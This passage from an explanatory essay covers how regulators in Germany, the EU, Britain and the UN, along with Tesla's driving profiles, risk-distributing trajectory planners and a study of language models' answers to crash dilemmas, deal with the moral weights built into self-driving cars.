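The Utrecht researchers consider separate goal functions for groups with different values, but these cause problems when members of different groups meet. Suppose 60 per cent of people belong to group X and 40 per cent to group Y, and every car follows its owner's group. All owners get the rule they prefer, but a pedestrian who meets a random car gets the rule she prefers only if she and the owner belong to the same group. The chance of that is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52 per cent. If every car followed group X, 60 per cent of pedestrians would get the rule they prefer, so separate functions favour owners over the people outside their cars.

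Cars could follow the victim's values instead, but they would need to know those values, and most emergencies involve people from more than one group. The main proposal by Gros and colleagues avoids this difficulty by keeping one goal function and continually revising it in response to stakeholders' feedback. Identifying groups could still help with these revisions, because it would show whose objections the current function ignores.

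### What laws and official guidance require

Germany's transport ministry appointed an ethics commission on automated driving in 2016, and the commission published 20 rules in 2017. It ruled out offsetting victims against each other or distinguishing between them by personal features such as age, sex, or physical or mental constitution. Bracanović quotes its conclusion that it is impermissible "to sacrifice one person in order to save several others".

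Yet the commission considered that general programming to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable. These positions are compatible if the program lowers everybody's risk before anyone knows who the victims will be. Another rule forbids the people who create the risks of mobility to sacrifice people who are not involved. The commission was also uneasy about a compulsory setting and warned that the state would be acting "in a very paternalistic manner" if it prescribed the correct ethical choice.

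Germany's Autonomous Driving Act of 2021 added part of this to the Road Traffic Act. An autonomous vehicle must have an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If the system can't avoid harming one thing or another, it must give the highest priority to protecting human life. If it can't avoid endangering one life or another, it must not weigh those lives by personal characteristics. A German manufacturer therefore could not use the age weights from the Utrecht experiment or the Moral Machine.

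The Act doesn't specify whether a car should endanger one person to save two. Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, therefore refers to the Act's "(non-)regulation" of moral dilemmas. General criminal law doesn't easily settle such cases either. Paulo and colleagues explain that someone in Germany who kills another person to save her own life acts illegally but may go unpunished. According to the prevailing conservative view, this excuse covers only a decision by the person in danger, so the programmer would not be excused. They add that European human rights law requires states to protect life, and that this duty might even require a rule for such cases.

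The European Commission's expert group on the ethics of connected and automated vehicles, whose members included Bonnefon, published 20 recommendations in 2020. It advised governments and manufacturers to handle dilemmas through the general distribution of risk. The group considered a car's behaviour in a crash acceptable if it results from a program continually aimed at making roads safer and reducing inequalities between types of road user. It also recommended involving the public. Santoni de Sio and Fossa, who build on the group's report, treat the opportunity to influence transport policy as one of three ways automated driving affects people's autonomy.

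Unlike the group's advice, the Commission's 2022 technical regulation for approving fully automated vehicles is binding. Like the German Act, it forbids weighing lives by personal characteristics. Manufacturers also must not put the lives of people inside the vehicle above the lives of those outside, and the system should take account of how vulnerable different road users are. An ethical knob with an egoistic mode would probably not meet these requirements.

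In Britain, by contrast, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles for deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to improve road safety overall. Ministers must consult organisations that represent the industry, road users and road safety before they issue the statement. The government called for evidence on its content in June 2025 and planned to bring the whole scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

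The UN's draft regulation on automated driving systems, which a working party approved in January 2026, also uses a competent and careful driver as its benchmark. It requires manufacturers to present a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk, and to monitor vehicles after they go on sale. Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023) reports a researcher's similar view that the existing social contract around driving should apply to automated vehicles, and that this essentially solves the trolley problem. People already know roughly what they may expect of a careful driver, but the standard gives little guidance where careful drivers would disagree or would have no time to think.

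None of these documents bases its rules on surveyed preferences. The German and European groups consisted of appointed experts, the British Act relies on consultation and parliamentary approval, and the UN text comes from negotiations between governments with advice from industry. Consultation can reveal an objection that a survey would miss, but organised interests can take part more easily than individual pedestrians. Paulo and colleagues quote Bonnefon's complaint that German citizens had no chance to tell the ethics commission their preferences, even on points where the specialists disagreed.

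The bans on using personal features conflict with the average answers in the Moral Machine, but not clearly with public opinion, since most people chose equal treatment for sex and status when they had that option. The evidence on age is mixed, and legislators have required equal treatment there without waiting to find out whether the public supports it.

### Driving profiles

Manufacturers do not sell cars with an ethical knob, but some let owners choose how boldly the car drives. Tesla has offered several profiles for Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that a human must supervise. An early profile, Assertive, followed other vehicles more closely and changed lanes more often, and Tesla warned that it might perform "rolling stops", passing a stop sign slowly without halting.

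After talks with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 vehicles in early 2022 and disabled rolling stops with a software update. In October 2025, Tesla released a faster driving profile called Mad Max, and NHTSA asked for information about it. NHTSA stressed that the person behind the wheel remains responsible for obeying traffic law.

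These profiles are partial ethics settings, although Tesla presents them as driving styles. At 108 kilometres an hour, a one-second following gap is 30 metres and a two-second gap is 60. An owner who chooses the shorter gap may arrive sooner, but the people in front bear part of the added risk and cannot see which profile the car behind them is using. In the 2022 recall, the regulator acted against behaviour that broke a traffic rule and left owners free to choose between legal driving styles. This limit is workable for a system with a human supervisor, but it doesn't ensure that the remaining choices are fair to people outside the car.

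### Planners that distribute risk

Geisslinger and colleagues take up the European expert group's advice in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*. Their software estimates the risk each possible path poses to every road user and combines five principles to choose between paths: minimise the total risk, prioritise the worst-off, treat people equally, take account of responsibility, and keep risks below an acceptable maximum. They tested it in 2,000 simulated traffic situations and published the code.

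A simplified, invented example using three of the principles shows why their weights matter. On path A, a cyclist and a passenger each face a risk of 4 in 10 million. On path B, the cyclist's risk is 6 in 10 million and the passenger's is 1 in 10 million.

| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Total risk | 8 | 7 |
| Difference between the two people | 0 | 5 |
| Risk to the worst-off person | 4 | 6 |
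| Score with weights 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 | 6.8 | 6.7 |
| Score with weights 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 | 5.6 | 6.4 |

Lower scores are better, so the car takes path B under the first set of weights and path A under the second. Neither set uses anyone's age or sex, and both apply the same formula to the cyclist and the passenger. Path B has the lower total risk, but the cyclist bears most of it and may never have agreed to do so.

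A planner of this kind makes the moral choice visible, because a regulator can read the weights and calculate what would happen if they changed. Somebody still has to set the weights, and a survey could help if it asked people how to divide small risks.

### Weights inside language models

Some engineers propose letting large language models, the technology behind chatbots, interpret traffic and choose a vehicle's actions. The choices of such a system may reflect moral weights that nobody wrote into it. Xu, Sengar and colleagues (2025), in *Where is morality on wheels?*, used language models as the respondents in a choice experiment. In every scenario, a car's brakes have failed and it must sacrifice either its passengers or a group of pedestrians. The researchers varied the size of each group, the share of people aged 5 to 29, the share of women, the risk of death, and whether the pedestrians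 were crossing legally. They gave all 13,122 combinations to five models.

Two of the models, GPT-4o Mini and Mistral-Large, saved the pedestrians every time. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o nearly always did. Xu and colleagues interpret this as a tendency to minimise overall harm, but saving the pedestrians does not minimise harm in every case. In some scenarios, six passengers each face a 60 per cent risk of death and two pedestrians each face a 40 per cent risk. Saving the pedestrians then means 3.6 expected deaths instead of 0.8.

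Only GPT-4 varied its choices enough for the researchers to estimate a logit model. The weights show that it was more likely to save both passengers and pedestrians if they were young or female. The published weights give the following estimates for the scenario with six passengers and two pedestrians, if the pedestrians are men outside the 5–29 age group and their crossing behaviour is at the logit model's baseline.

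| The six passengers | Estimated chance that GPT-4 saves them |
|---|---|
| Men outside the 5–29 age group | 6% |
| Men aged 5–29 | 36% |
| Women aged 5–29 | 65% |

The percentages are rough because some of the weights behind them have wide margins of error. The effects of age and sex are much better established. A car that followed these choices would break the German and European bans on weighing lives by personal characteristics, although no engineer had programmed it to do so.

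Xu and colleagues see the models' preference for young people and larger groups as a sign that the models share human values, but they also note that the models strongly favoured pedestrians, whereas people do so only mildly. Even a close match with average human choices would not by itself justify the weights. The models also differ from one another. Three of GPT-4's successors from the same company hardly ever saved the passengers, so a manufacturer that replaced one model with another could change who dies in a crash without anyone deciding on a new rule.

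The study tested written dilemmas, not cars, and companies have since replaced all five models. The researchers also revised the instructions over several rounds until the answers were stable, so other wordings might produce different weights. Still, a regulator could use their method to test for a banned distinction, even when nobody can read the rule inside the program. An inspector would change only the age or sex of the people in a scenario and check whether the system's choice changes.
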